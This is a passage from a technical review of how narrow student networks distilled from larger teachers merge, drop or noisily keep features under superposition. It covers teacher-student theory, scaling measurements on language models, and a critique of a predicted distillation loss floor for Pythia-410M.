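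The networks so far reconstruct a list of features that they receive as input. A student has a different task, since it must reproduce the output of another network. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, studied the simplest version of this task. Teacher and student each have one hidden layer:

teacher(x) = Σ_j σ(v_j·x), with N neurons

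student(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x), with m neurons, where m < N

The inputs x are Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction. The teacher's weight vectors v_j have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and all its neurons have the same output weight. The loss is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The activation function σ is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve.

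Each student neuron could copy one teacher neuron, or it could stand in for a group of them. For a group of ℓ neurons, Şimşek and colleagues proved that the best single neuron points along the average of the group's weight vectors, and that its loss is

L(ℓ) = ℓ/3 − (2ℓ²/π) arcsin(1/(2ℓ))

This error is 0 for one neuron, 0.023 for two, 0.041 for three and 0.057 for four. Leaving out a teacher neuron gives an error of 1/3, so averaging neurons produces far less error than dropping them.

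Suppose a student has two neurons and its teacher has four. If each student neuron averages two teacher neurons, the total loss is 2 × 0.023 = 0.046. If one student neuron copies a teacher neuron and the other averages the remaining three, the total loss is 0.041. The uneven split has a lower loss because each neuron added to a group increases the loss by a little less than the one before.

The theorem extends this to any size. In a copy-average solution, each student neuron optimally replaces one teacher neuron or a separate group of them. In the copy-average solution with the lowest loss, m − 1 student neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the last one averages the remaining N − m + 1. Other kinds of solution could have lower loss. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that none does when the student is small enough relative to the teacher, but they have not proved it.

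To find out what training does, they simulated gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. For students with 8, 12 or 16 neurons, the result depended on the ratio of student to teacher neurons:

| Student neurons / teacher neurons | Where training ended |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | The best copy-average solution, in every run |
| About 0.46 to 0.6 | That solution in some runs, approximate copies only in others |
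| Above about 0.6 | Approximate copies only, in every run |

In the "approximate copies" solutions, each student neuron nearly matches a different teacher neuron, and small adjustments partly make up for the unmatched teacher neurons. These solutions have lower loss than the copy-average ones only when the ratio of student to teacher width is above about 0.75, so between 0.6 and 0.75, training always ended at a worse solution than the best copy-average one. Şimşek and colleagues therefore suggest initializing a student almost as wide as its teacher with copies, and a much narrower one with copies plus one average.

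In training runs with 64 teacher neurons and up to 8 student neurons, all the student neurons first moved towards the average of the whole teacher, and all but one later specialised. A student that stopped training early would have merged more of the teacher than its size required.

Results with ReLU neurons are similar but less regular. Students with 4 neurons ended near a copy-only solution when the teacher had 5 neurons, and near a copy-average solution when it had 8 or 16. Students with 12 neurons ended near a copy-only solution when the teacher had 16 or 24 neurons, and near a copy-average solution when it had 32. The outcome therefore did not depend only on the ratio of student to teacher neurons, since it differed between 4 out of 8 and 12 out of 24. The theorem does not cover ReLU students with more than one neuron, and some of the ReLU runs failed to converge. Averaging large groups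 is also less effective with ReLU, because a single neuron's loss grows with the square of the group's size rather than roughly in proportion to it.

### Why the average does so well

The average works mainly because the error function is nearly a straight line over Gaussian inputs, where a linear fit explains 3/π, or about 95%, of its variance. The linear parts of several teacher neurons add up to a single linear function of the input, which one student neuron can reproduce. The student neuron misses the curved part of each teacher neuron, which adds about 1/3 − 1/π = 0.015 per neuron to the loss in large groups.

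With Gaussian inputs, practically every teacher neuron responds to some degree on every input, whereas a sparse feature is usually off. In the two-feature calculation, merging rare, independent features produces almost as much error as dropping one of them, because c is close to zero.

The teacher's single output also matters, because the student only has to match the total of the teacher's neurons and doesn't have to represent which of them responded. In a language model, two features may raise the probabilities of different words, and a student that kept only the features' sum would raise the probabilities of both sets of words whenever either feature was active. Merging should therefore do less damage when two features have similar effects on the output. If their effects were identical and additive, the student could match the output using only the sum.

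When the teacher's neurons all have equal output weights, the loss doesn't depend on which ones the student copies and which it averages. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) kept the Gaussian inputs and perpendicular teacher neurons but made the output weights unequal. The neuron of rank r had a weight proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1/2. A student with m neurons then learned roughly the m strongest teacher neurons, up to a logarithmic factor. The neurons it left out set a minimum loss that scales as m^(1−2β), so at β = 1, halving the student's width doubles the minimum loss.

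This student dropped neurons instead of averaging them partly because their weights were unequal and partly because Ren and colleagues chose an activation function with no linear or quadratic part. A direction halfway between two perpendicular teacher neurons has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If the neurons are linear, that direction's match to their total is proportional to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, compared with 1 for copying one of them. If they are fourth-degree, the cosines are raised to the fourth power and the match is only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so copying is better than averaging even when the two neurons are equally important.

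Şimşek and colleagues leave open whether their advice on starting weights holds for other input distributions, overlapping teacher directions or unequal output weights. A language model differs from their setting in all three ways. Their results show that a trained student can merge what it has no room to copy, but the thresholds of 0.46 and 0.6 are weak evidence of how narrow a language model must be before merging occurs.

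### Storing a feature and computing it

A student with too few neurons may be unable to compute a feature even if it has room to store it. Most toy models of superposition don't test this because, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes, they require largely trivial computation. They receive the features as inputs, whereas a student distilled from a language model has to work out from the text whether, say, a passage is both in French and about law.

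Adler and Shavit proved by a counting argument that computing features can need far more width than storing them. Suppose an architecture must be able to compute whether both inputs are on in each of N given pairs, and to output the answers in any order. There are N! possible orders, and the network needs different weights for each, so the weights must hold about N log N bits. A layer of width m has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least on the order of N log N. Allowing the network to make some errors changes this bound by at most a constant factor.

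A network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 100,000 features at width 1,000 and about 28,000 at width 500, so halving the width cuts the limit to little more than a quarter. The limit on how many features a network can store is exponential in its width, so it falls even faster proportionally, but it starts so high that a shrinking network is likely to reach the computation limit first. A student that imitates only one teacher may need less width than the bound requires.

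The bound allows a network to compute more features than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues found a small example by training a network to output the absolute values of sparse inputs. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative, but the trained network shared neurons between inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, an active input could wrongly excite an unrelated output, but another neuron then pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

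### A disputed example

One of the best-known trained examples probably computes all its features instead of merging them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss per feature of 1/12, or 0.083, because the loss on each ignored feature is 1/6, the average of ReLU(x)². The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed all 100 functions with its 50 neurons.

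Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network carried its inputs in random directions that were only approximately perpendicular, and a bypass around the hidden layer added the inputs to the output. Small amounts of each input therefore leaked into the outputs for the others. The hidden neurons had to produce

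ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the correction for the leakage. Part of their task was thus an ordinary linear mixture of the inputs, and they could lower the loss by reproducing some of it.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the obvious strategy disappeared for sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixture also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the mixture. With random mixtures, the loss fell as the mixture became stronger, up to a point. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 strongest directions of the mixture. A network they built by hand from M beat the obvious strategy but did not match the trained network, so part of the mechanism is unexplained and the word "probably" in the title is still warranted. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs.

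Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the bypass and changed the loss. Each input was active with probability 0.02. Under the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions almost perfectly and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Raising errors to a higher power makes a few large errors outweigh many small ones, so the loss heavily penalizes ignoring a feature. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly.

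The network trained on fourth-power loss gave each feature a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity that one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. The largest output switched to the second feature in every case they tried. Because features shared neurons, the network made its outputs systematically too small, which kept an active feature from leaking too strongly into the outputs of inactive ones. Even so, the obvious strategy's fourth-power loss was about 28 times as high as the network's.

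The squared-error result is probably the closer guide to how a student behaves, because the usual distillation loss is roughly quadratic when errors are small. It suggests that a network with too few neurons may drop some computations entirely, even though it could perform all of them approximately. The comparison of the two solutions' errors covered only inputs where the feature in question was positive, so it left out leakage into inactive outputs. It is therefore unclear whether the squared-error network found the best solution available or whether sharing would also have given a lower total squared error.

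## Whether narrower networks lose features or represent them less cleanly

A network with too few dimensions can leave out some features and represent the rest well, or it can represent all of them with more interference. A distilled student that leaves features out would not respond at all to some properties its teacher detects, while one that keeps them all would respond to every property, but less accurately. Loss also rises at different rates in the two kinds of network as they get narrower, so comparing loss across widths is a way to tell them apart without examining their internals.

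### Weak and strong superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues on features whose frequency falls with rank:

p_i ∝ i^(−α)

Feature 1 is the most common, and a larger α makes the rest rarer. The strength of the weight decay, γ, was varied to control how many features the network represented.

Weight decay acts against rare features because it shrinks every vector at the same rate, while training lengthens a feature's vector only when the feature occurs. A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose that active values are uniform between 0 and 2, and ignore overlaps and biases. The loss from feature i is then (4/3) p_i (1 − |w_i|²)². Under plain gradient descent, growth and decay balance when

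|w_i|² = 1 − 3γ / (16 p_i)

A feature with p_i below 3γ/16 ends up with no vector, and a feature twice as frequent has a vector with a squared length of one half. Most optimisers rescale gradients, which would change these numbers. Liu and colleagues also used negative values of γ, which pull the length of every vector towards 1, however rare the feature.

With strong positive weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, in nearly perpendicular directions, which is called weak superposition. With negative weight decay, it represented all the features in overlapping directions, which is called strong superposition.

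Factors other than weight decay also affect whether a narrower network loses features or represents them less cleanly. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, and their narrower networks still left out some features and represented the others less cleanly. Developers commonly train language models with some positive weight decay, so no one can tell a model's regime from its training settings.

### What halving the width costs

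In ideal weak superposition, a network of width m represents the m most frequent features perfectly, and its loss comes from the others. If they are rare, each costs an amount proportional to p_i, so the loss is proportional to their summed frequency. For α = 1.5,

Σ_{i>m} i^(−1.5) ≈ 2/√m

when there are far more features than dimensions. Halving m therefore multiplies the loss by √2, or about 1.4. With 50,000 features, those ranked below 1,024 account for 2.1% of all feature occurrences, and those ranked below 512 for 3.1%. (The ratio here is nearer 1.5 because the list of features is finite.) A network that loses half its width in this regime loses hundreds of features, but they are the ones it seldom needed.

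In strong superposition the loss comes from overlap, and there is a limit to how small the overlaps can be. Take N vectors of length 1 in m dimensions and write all their dot products in an N × N matrix. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to N, and at most m of them can be nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues are equal, and is then N²/m. Subtracting the N diagonal entries and dividing by the N(N − 1) others gives the lowest possible average squared overlap:

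κ² = (N − m) / (m(N − 1))

When N is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m. With 50,000 features, roughly the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, κ² is about 0.00096 at a width of 1,024 and 0.0039 at a width of 256. The typical overlap, κ, is then 0.03 in the wider layer (an angle of about 88 degrees) and 0.06 in the narrower one (about 86 degrees).

Even overlaps that small add up. In Guo and colleagues' example of 50 active features with an average value of 1, the noise on each reading would have a standard deviation of 0.25 at width 1,024 and 0.51 at width 256, so a weakly active feature would be hard to distinguish from an inactive one in the narrower layer.

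When Guo and colleagues forced all the vectors to have the same length, training brought the average squared overlap to the limit at every width they tested. Every pair can have an overlap of exactly κ only if the number of features, N, is at most m(m + 1)/2, where m is the width. This maximum is 524,800 for a width of 1,024 but only 32,896 for a width of 256, so in the narrower layer some pairs of the 50,000 features have to overlap more than others.

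Because the error in a reading grows with the squared overlap, the loss in strong superposition falls roughly as 1/m, so halving the width roughly doubles it. This holds as long as the feature frequencies do not fall too steeply. Liu and colleagues give the exponent as the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), which puts α = 1.5 at the border. Shi and colleagues say the 1/m rule depends on the distribution of features as well as on the geometry.

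| Frequency exponent α | Weak superposition: halving the width multiplies loss by | Strong superposition: halving the width multiplies loss by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Guo and colleagues found that, well above the critical width, the interference from representing all the features adds much less to the loss than leaving features out. The doubling therefore starts from a smaller loss, so the larger factors in the right-hand column do not mean that keeping every feature is the worse choice.

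### Rare features do worse even when the network keeps them

Under strong superposition, networks represent frequent features more cleanly than rare ones. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features had vectors of about length 1 with small, nearly equal overlaps, while the rare ones had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. The network writes and reads each feature with the same vector, so a vector of length 0.7 returns only 0.49 of the feature's value before any bias. The larger overlaps add noise to that weakened signal.

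Guo and colleagues agree about the noise but not about the vector lengths. They measured each feature's effective share of the dimensions, which, like capacity, runs from 0 to 1. The variance of the noise on a feature is roughly inversely proportional to this share. More frequent features had larger shares, but their vectors were slightly shorter than those of rare features. This is because a rare feature's noisier reading needs a more negative bias, and its vector has to be longer to compensate.

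The two groups of networks differed in several ways, including how they were trained. Liu and colleagues pulled the lengths towards 1 during training, while Guo and colleagues left them free and used a gentle frequency exponent of 0.2 in their detailed comparison. No experiment has shown which difference matters. Until one does, the length of a feature's vector is a poor guide to how well a student represents the feature, and the interference on the feature's reading is a better guide.

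The distinction between a lost feature and a badly represented one can also be unclear. At moderate frequency exponents, up to about 1, features in the narrow networks of Guo and colleagues fell into two clearly separate groups, one with substantial vectors and one with almost none. At an exponent of 2 the groups merged and vector length changed continuously with rank, so there was no particular rank at which features stopped being represented. A student trained on features with such uneven frequencies might lose the rare ones gradually, and the number counted as lost would depend on the threshold the experimenter chose.

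### Measurements on language models

Liu and colleagues tested which regime applies to real models by examining four open model families: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated tokens as the features. A language model's output layer has one vector for each token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector and the last hidden state. If two tokens' vectors overlap, a hidden state that raises the logit of one also raises the logit of the other.

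The average squared overlap was near 1/m, as strong superposition predicts, although Liu and colleagues call these data "quite noisy". They also fitted the models' losses with a term that falls as a power of width, and the exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. At that exponent, halving the width would multiply the width-dependent part of the loss by about 1.9, close to the predicted doubling.

The exponent is the more informative of the two results. Token frequencies fall roughly as 1 over rank, so α is close to 1, and at that value weak superposition predicts that loss hardly depends on width. With 50,000 tokens and α = 1, a model that represented only the most common tokens would miss about 34% of running text at width 1,024 and 40% at width 512, so halving the width would raise the loss by only 18%. The fitted exponent of 0.91 implies a much larger increase.

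The overlaps are weaker evidence, because vectors pointing in random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The output layer starts as a matrix of random numbers, so it would have this average before any training. The measurement is evidence against most tokens sharing a few directions, but it cannot show that training arranged the vectors to limit interference.

Another weakness of the fitted exponent is that larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. Loss also falls with depth, which Liu and colleagues, in their study of depth, attribute to similar layers averaging out one another's errors, though they could not exclude other mechanisms. If width and depth always grew together, a fall in loss caused entirely by added layers would look like an effect of width.

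Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate the two. They fitted

loss = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

where ℓ is the number of layers, c_m and c_ℓ are constants, and L_0 is the loss that no model can remove. For Pythia, they first estimated the loss each model would reach with unlimited training, and then fitted these estimates for the six largest models. The formula matched well, but they had fixed both exponents at 1 in advance, and a fit of three constants to six points is not a demanding test. Liu and Gore themselves regard the Pythia results on width and depth as less conclusive than those on training time. The published losses of the Chinchilla models, which cover more widths and depths, supported the formula better. A third family, Farseer, could not help at all here, because its width is exactly proportional to its depth.

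In this formula, when a model has the best width and depth for its number of parameters, limited width causes twice as much loss as limited depth. Lack of width would then be the largest single source of added loss when shrinking a well-proportioned model, but a third of the combined loss would come from limited depth rather than a lack of room for features.

Liu and Gore also describe the more common view that loss follows a power law because the data follow one. On this view, a model learns frequent features or skills first, and its loss reflects the ones it has not yet learned, much as in weak superposition. They suggest that both accounts may be right at different stages of training, and that the statistics of the data matter most early on, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens.

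Independent support is limited so far. Guo and colleagues belong to the group that did the original work, as do Liu and Gore. Guo and colleagues' formulas for the loss agree with an earlier calculation by Cowsik and colleagues, who assumed a network that treats all features alike. Shi and colleagues, who are not part of the group, conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what makes loss fall with width in the whole network.

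### From separately trained models to students

None of the models in these families was distilled from a larger one in the same comparison. Their developers trained them on text, and the fits compare how well they predict it. If Liu and Gore's formula also held for students, a student with half its teacher's width and the same depth would have a next-token loss c_m/m higher than the teacher's, where m is the teacher's width. At a quarter of the width, the difference would be 3c_m/m. But a student trains on the teacher's probabilities, which reflect the teacher's own interference, and nobody has shown that c_m is the same for a student as for a model trained on text.

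The sizes of the tested models are also a problem. Liu and Gore left the two smallest Pythia models out of their fit because factors other than width and depth affected their losses too much. The narrowest model they kept was Pythia-410M, with a width of 1,024. Sarkar and Deka use this model as the teacher in their experiments, and they predict that a student drops every feature beyond a cutoff set by its width. Liu and Gore therefore tested the formula only on models at least as wide as the widest of those students, while the toy model of Guo and colleagues suggests that missing features would appear in narrow models.

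Tokens are also an unusually favourable kind of feature, because the output layer has a vector for each of them by design, whether or not the rest of the model uses it well. No vector is reserved for a feature such as "this passage is sarcastic", so a student could be in strong superposition at its output layer while missing many of the teacher's more abstract features. When networks have to compute their features, squared error can favour dropping them, as it did for half the features in the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained.

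Their study also offers a way to tell the two outcomes apart when the experimenter knows the features. They measured the error on each feature and divided the standard deviation of these errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half share the error equally, and 0 if every feature has the same error. It was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for those trained on higher powers of the error. Total loss, which distillation experiments usually report, doesn't show how the error is distributed across features.

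Another test would vary the inputs instead of the width. Under Guo and colleagues' formulas, doubling the average number of active features would double the loss in a network missing most of its features and nearly quadruple it in one that represents them all. Shi and colleagues call more generally for tests of whether interference predicts how loss changes with width and feature statistics. For a language model, it would be difficult to find texts that differ in the number of active features and in little else.

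Looking at individual neurons would be less reliable. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studies "Rosetta neurons", which respond in matching ways in separately trained networks. Its mathematical model assumes that networks of every size have more features than neurons, and that they represent important features cleanly but leave less important ones more mixed together. In this model, a feature produces a matching neuron only if its signal is strong enough compared with the interference, which differs between networks. If this is right, a feature with a recognisable neuron in the teacher might have none in the student but still be present there, spread over many neurons and harder to read.

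## A predicted lower limit on distillation loss, and its test on Pythia-410M

Sarkar and Deka derived a numerical prediction from the idea that a narrow student drops features. They argue that each student width has a loss floor, a level of distillation loss that better training cannot get below. They calculate this floor from a count of the teacher's features, so an engineer could in principle estimate how well a student of a given width will do before training it. When they distilled Pythia-410M into students of five widths, the narrower students ended with higher losses, as predicted. But there are several other possible explanations for this ordering, and the calculation also has problems.

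### From a feature count to a loss floor

Sarkar and Deka's three assumptions (sparse features, a bottleneck in the student's hidden layer, and room allocated by importance) leave only one number to find, which is how many features fit. They put the limit for a student of width m at m × g features, where

g = 1 / (p ln(1/p))

and p is the average activation probability. Sparser features pack more densely, so g is about 4.3 at p = 0.1 and 145 at p = 0.001.

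The formula matches the earlier result from compressed sensing that recovering k active features out of N takes a width of order k ln(N/k). Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero list of values from a few measurements. Replacing k with pN and setting the unspecified constant to 1 gives a width of N p ln(1/p), which is N/g. Guo and colleagues derived the same expression, A ln(N/A), for the critical width, also only up to a constant factor.

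To apply the formula to Pythia-410M, Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders on 300 million tokens. They counted 28,665 features, with an average activation probability of about 0.8%, which makes g about 27. A student of width 128 has room for about 3,446 features and drops the other 88%. Representing all 28,665 would take a width of about 1,065.

The dropped features determine the floor:

floor ∝ Σ_{i > mg} I_i

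Here feature 1 is the most important, and the sum covers every feature beyond the cutoff. A student can drop most of the features and still keep most of the total importance. Suppose that I_i is proportional to 1/i, the pattern that Sarkar and Deka use in their toy model and say matches the features they measured. The 25,219 features that the narrowest student drops then hold only about 20% of the total importance. The same calculation for all five students gives:

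| Student width | Parameters | Features kept | Share of importance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 12% | 20% |
| 256 | 45 million | 24% | 13% |
| 512 | 127 million | 48% | 7% |
| 768 | 247 million | 72% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 96% | 0.4% |

### Problems with the capacity function

When features are always active, p is 1 and ln(1/p) is 0, so the formula for g divides by zero. Sarkar and Deka list g as 1 in this case, which is correct because dense features need a dimension each, but it does not follow from their formula. As p rises from zero, g falls to a minimum of about 2.7 at p = 0.37, then rises again to 10.5 at p = 0.9. This would mean that a network could fit more than ten nearly always active features into each dimension. The formula is therefore an approximation for sparse features only. This has little effect on the Pythia estimate, where p is below 0.01.

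The constant matters more. Compressed sensing gives the required width only up to a constant factor, and the argument does not determine that factor for a Transformer. If it were 2 instead of 1, the width-128 student could represent 1,723 features, and the critical width would double to 2,130.

A Transformer may also be unable to read features as efficiently as the formula requires. The compressed-sensing result relies on a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input, which a network's next layer does not do. Fixed linear readouts need roughly four times the width when twice as many features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that adding a bias and a nonlinear activation function to each readout does not help much.

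Their bound requires a small error on every possible combination of active features, while a student needs only a small error on average, so the bound doesn't rule out a budget of m × g features. But a student that kept that many would probably have to read them with considerable noise, and the floor formula has no term for noise because it treats each feature as either perfectly represented or absent.

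Using a single average for p adds another error, because features differ greatly in how often they occur. If the most important features are also more frequent than average, fewer of them fit in the student. For example, if the top 3,446 features account for half of the roughly 220 features active on each token, their average activation probability is 3.2%, g falls to about 9, and the width-128 student has room for only about 1,160 of them.

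The critical width of 1,065 exceeds Pythia-410M's width of 1,024, so according to the formula the teacher itself is too narrow for features that Sarkar and Deka measured in its activations. The gap is only 4%, which could mean that the teacher uses almost all its capacity, although this interpretation depends heavily on the autoencoder. The critical width is roughly the number of active features per token multiplied by a logarithm, and the experimenter influences the number of active features by choosing the penalty on them. With 100 active features per token instead of 220, and the same total number of features, the critical width would be about 570, and the two widest students would lose nothing. The total also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary.

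The critical width also depends on the layer. Sarkar and Deka trained autoencoders on layers 8, 12 and 16, and at layer 8 they found more active features per token and almost no unused dictionary entries. Both properties would raise the critical width further above the teacher's actual width.

### The toy test

Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on 48 configurations of a toy model. They varied the number of features, the teacher's width and the sparsity, and gave feature i an importance of 1/i. The median accuracy of the predicted floors was above 93%. A simpler formula that allowed one feature per dimension did much worse when features were sparse. The students reached their floors within about 200 training steps, so too little training probably didn't cause the floors.

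The 100% accuracy at p = 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because g is 21.7 at that sparsity. By the formula, all 20 features of a medium-sized toy model can then fit into a single dimension, so it predicts a floor of zero for a student of any width. But one number cannot hold 20 such features. Even if only one feature is active, the number could be a large value of a feature with a small weight or a small value of a feature with a large weight, and no decoder can tell which.

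A predicted floor near zero may also be right because features this rare add little to the loss even when the network drops them. If active values are uniform between 0 and 1, dropping a feature of importance 1 adds about p/3, or 0.0033, to the loss. Dropping all 20 features, with importances of 1/i, would add only about 0.012. The toy results support the general idea that sparser features leave lower floors, but they are weaker evidence for the exact number of features that fit.

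### Five students of Pythia-410M

For the main test, Sarkar and Deka trained each student for 30,000 steps at a temperature of 2, on about 0.5 billion tokens in total. They defined the floor as the average evaluation loss over the last tenth of training. It was 1.320 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms) per token at width 128 and 0.586 at width 1,024. For tokens drawn from the teacher's target distribution, the narrowest student would typically assign about a quarter of the probability that the teacher did, and the widest student a little over half.

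The widest student has the same number of layers, width and vocabulary as the teacher, so it could match the teacher exactly by having the same weights. Its lowest possible loss is therefore zero, and the 0.586 nats that remained must come from training rather than limited capacity.

Flat loss curves at the end of training are weak evidence of a floor here. Half a billion tokens is very little training for the width-1,024 student, which saw about 1.2 tokens per parameter, while the width-128 student saw about 27. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a much larger study, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained many of their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for ordinary pretraining. The learning rate for the two students also fell towards zero along a cosine curve, and loss usually levels off under such a schedule whether or not the network could still improve.

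Sarkar and Deka also trained the width-128 student from two random seeds, and the final losses differed by only 0.24%. They take this to confirm that the floor is deterministic. The small difference shows that the result is reproducible, but stopping training too early would also give reproducible results.

To account for the widest student's loss, they split the floor into a part that follows the predicted loss of importance, which shrinks as width grows, and a constant they call an architectural baseline. The predicted loss of importance is close to zero at width 1,024, so the constant accounts for almost all of the 0.586 nats. The name "architectural" is misleading, because the widest student and the teacher have the same architecture. If the constant measures unfinished training, there is no reason to expect it to be the same for all five students, because the amount of training relative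 to size differed so much between them.

### What the fit can test

The two-part formula fits the five losses with an R² of 0.993, which sounds like strong support for the theory. But a short calculation shows how little this number depends on the theory's central claim. If importance falls as 1/i, the importance lost by a student of width m is proportional to

ln(N / (mg)) = ln(N/g) − ln m

The term ln(N/g) is the same for every student, so the fitted constant absorbs it. Any value of g that puts the critical width above 1,024 would fit the five losses equally well. The fit therefore tests only whether the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of width. It cannot show whether a student of width 128 keeps 3,446 features or half as many.

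Five points are also too few for a strict test of the straight line. If the losses instead fell as 1/m towards a constant, and matched the measured values at widths 128 and 1,024, a straight line fitted to those five losses against log width would still have an R² of 0.93. The measured R² is higher, which somewhat favours the logarithmic shape, but the difference is too small to identify what causes it.

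Sarkar and Deka also overstate the method's practical use when they say that autoencoder measurements alone can predict how well distillation will work. They had to fit the constant to finished distillation runs. The autoencoder gives the floor as a sum of importances, and converting that sum to nats and adding the constant requires at least two trained students.

The measure of importance may be wrong. Sarkar and Deka ranked features by how strongly they activate, not by how much they affect the teacher's output probabilities. A weakly active feature that determines which of two common words is more likely may matter more than a strongly active one that has little effect on the next token. Because the student's loss depends on outputs, a student that used its capacity well would not necessarily keep the highest-ranked features. To test the ranking, a researcher could remove each feature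 from the teacher's activations and measure how much the predictions changed.

### How quickly loss rises as width shrinks

The shape of the curve should also help show whether students drop features or keep them with more overlap. Liu and colleagues' account predicts that halving the width roughly doubles the loss in networks that keep all their features. In Sarkar and Deka's students, three halvings of the width, from 1,024 to 128, raise the loss by a factor of only 2.25. That is about 31% per halving, or an exponent of about 0.39 instead of 1. Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that the students kept all the features with more overlap.

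However, the exponent depends on whether the loss also includes a constant. A curve that falls exactly as 1/m toward a constant of 0.48 nats passes through the measured losses of both the narrowest and the widest student. A constant of that size is plausible, because the widest student has 0.586 nats of loss that its width cannot explain. The three students in between could help test this curve, but only if unfinished training added the same amount to every student's loss.

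It probably did not. The wide students had far fewer tokens per parameter, so longer training would probably lower their losses more than those of the narrow students. The curve would then become steeper and the exponent would rise. Sarkar and Deka would need much longer runs to measure how far it would rise.

Other training choices also affect a student's final loss. Sarkar and Deka say the floor persists across training methods and objectives, but Shivam Garg (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, lowered students' losses without changing their size or the number of training tokens. Early in training, Garg altered the inputs, for example by adding noise to the tokens or blending two documents, and trained the student to match the teacher on them. The best method lowered the loss by 0.025 nats for a student with 135 million parameters and by 0.020 nats for one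 with 0.5 billion. These improvements are small compared with 0.586 nats, but the smaller student's gain was 1.45 times the benefit of standard distillation over ordinary next-token training. Standard distillation had therefore not brought these students to a limit set by their width.

### Concepts that survived

Sarkar and Deka also used linear probes to test the students for six broad concepts. At width 128, where the theory predicts that 88% of the features are lost, the probe scores differed from the teacher's by only 1.27 points on average. They conclude that the students keep broad concepts and that the loss floor comes from dropping many fine-grained features, each of little importance.

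That is a reasonable explanation, but the probes would probably have given the same result if the student had kept all the features with more noise. A broad concept such as the language of a passage affects thousands of features and appears in many words, so a probe can combine many weak signals and average out much of the noise. The student would also still represent the concept if it had merged features within it. For example, a student that could no longer tell two French dialects apart would still represent the passage as French.

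Sarkar and Deka did not follow any individual feature from the teacher into a student, so they have not shown that the fine-grained features beyond the predicted cutoff are the ones that disappeared, or that any feature disappeared completely. They calculated the 88% figure from the formula rather than measuring it in the student.

### Student size at larger scale

Busbridge and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they trained for much longer and varied both networks. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and they trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They summarised almost 700 distillation runs in one formula, which has the form

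L_S = L_T + c (a / n^0.321 + b / D^0.637)^0.764

where L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, n is the student's number of parameters (not counting the token embeddings), and D is the number of tokens it trained on. The numbers a and b are constants, while c depends on how good the teacher is, in absolute terms and relative to the student. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

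Small students keep a higher loss in this formula too, even with unlimited data. Busbridge and colleagues found that the lowest loss a student could reach with the best possible teacher was consistent with what a network of the same size would reach by training directly on text. Their coefficients for ordinary training give a limit of about 2.38 nats for 198 million parameters and 1.99 nats for 1.82 billion. These values are extrapolated, but they support the idea that size alone imposes a lower limit on loss.

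They do not show that the limit comes from missing features. With unlimited data, the bracketed term shrinks as n^(−0.245). At fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so the term would shrink as m^(−0.49). This exponent is closer to the 0.39 or so for Sarkar and Deka's students than to the 1 expected from overlap. The resemblance could be a coincidence, because Busbridge and colleagues made their models deeper as well as wider, which would give an exponent of about 0.74 in width, and they measured loss on text instead of divergence from the teacher. Still, a general formula based on parameter counts, with no term for features, also gives a loss that rises slowly as width shrinks, so a slow rise is poor evidence for any particular theory of features.

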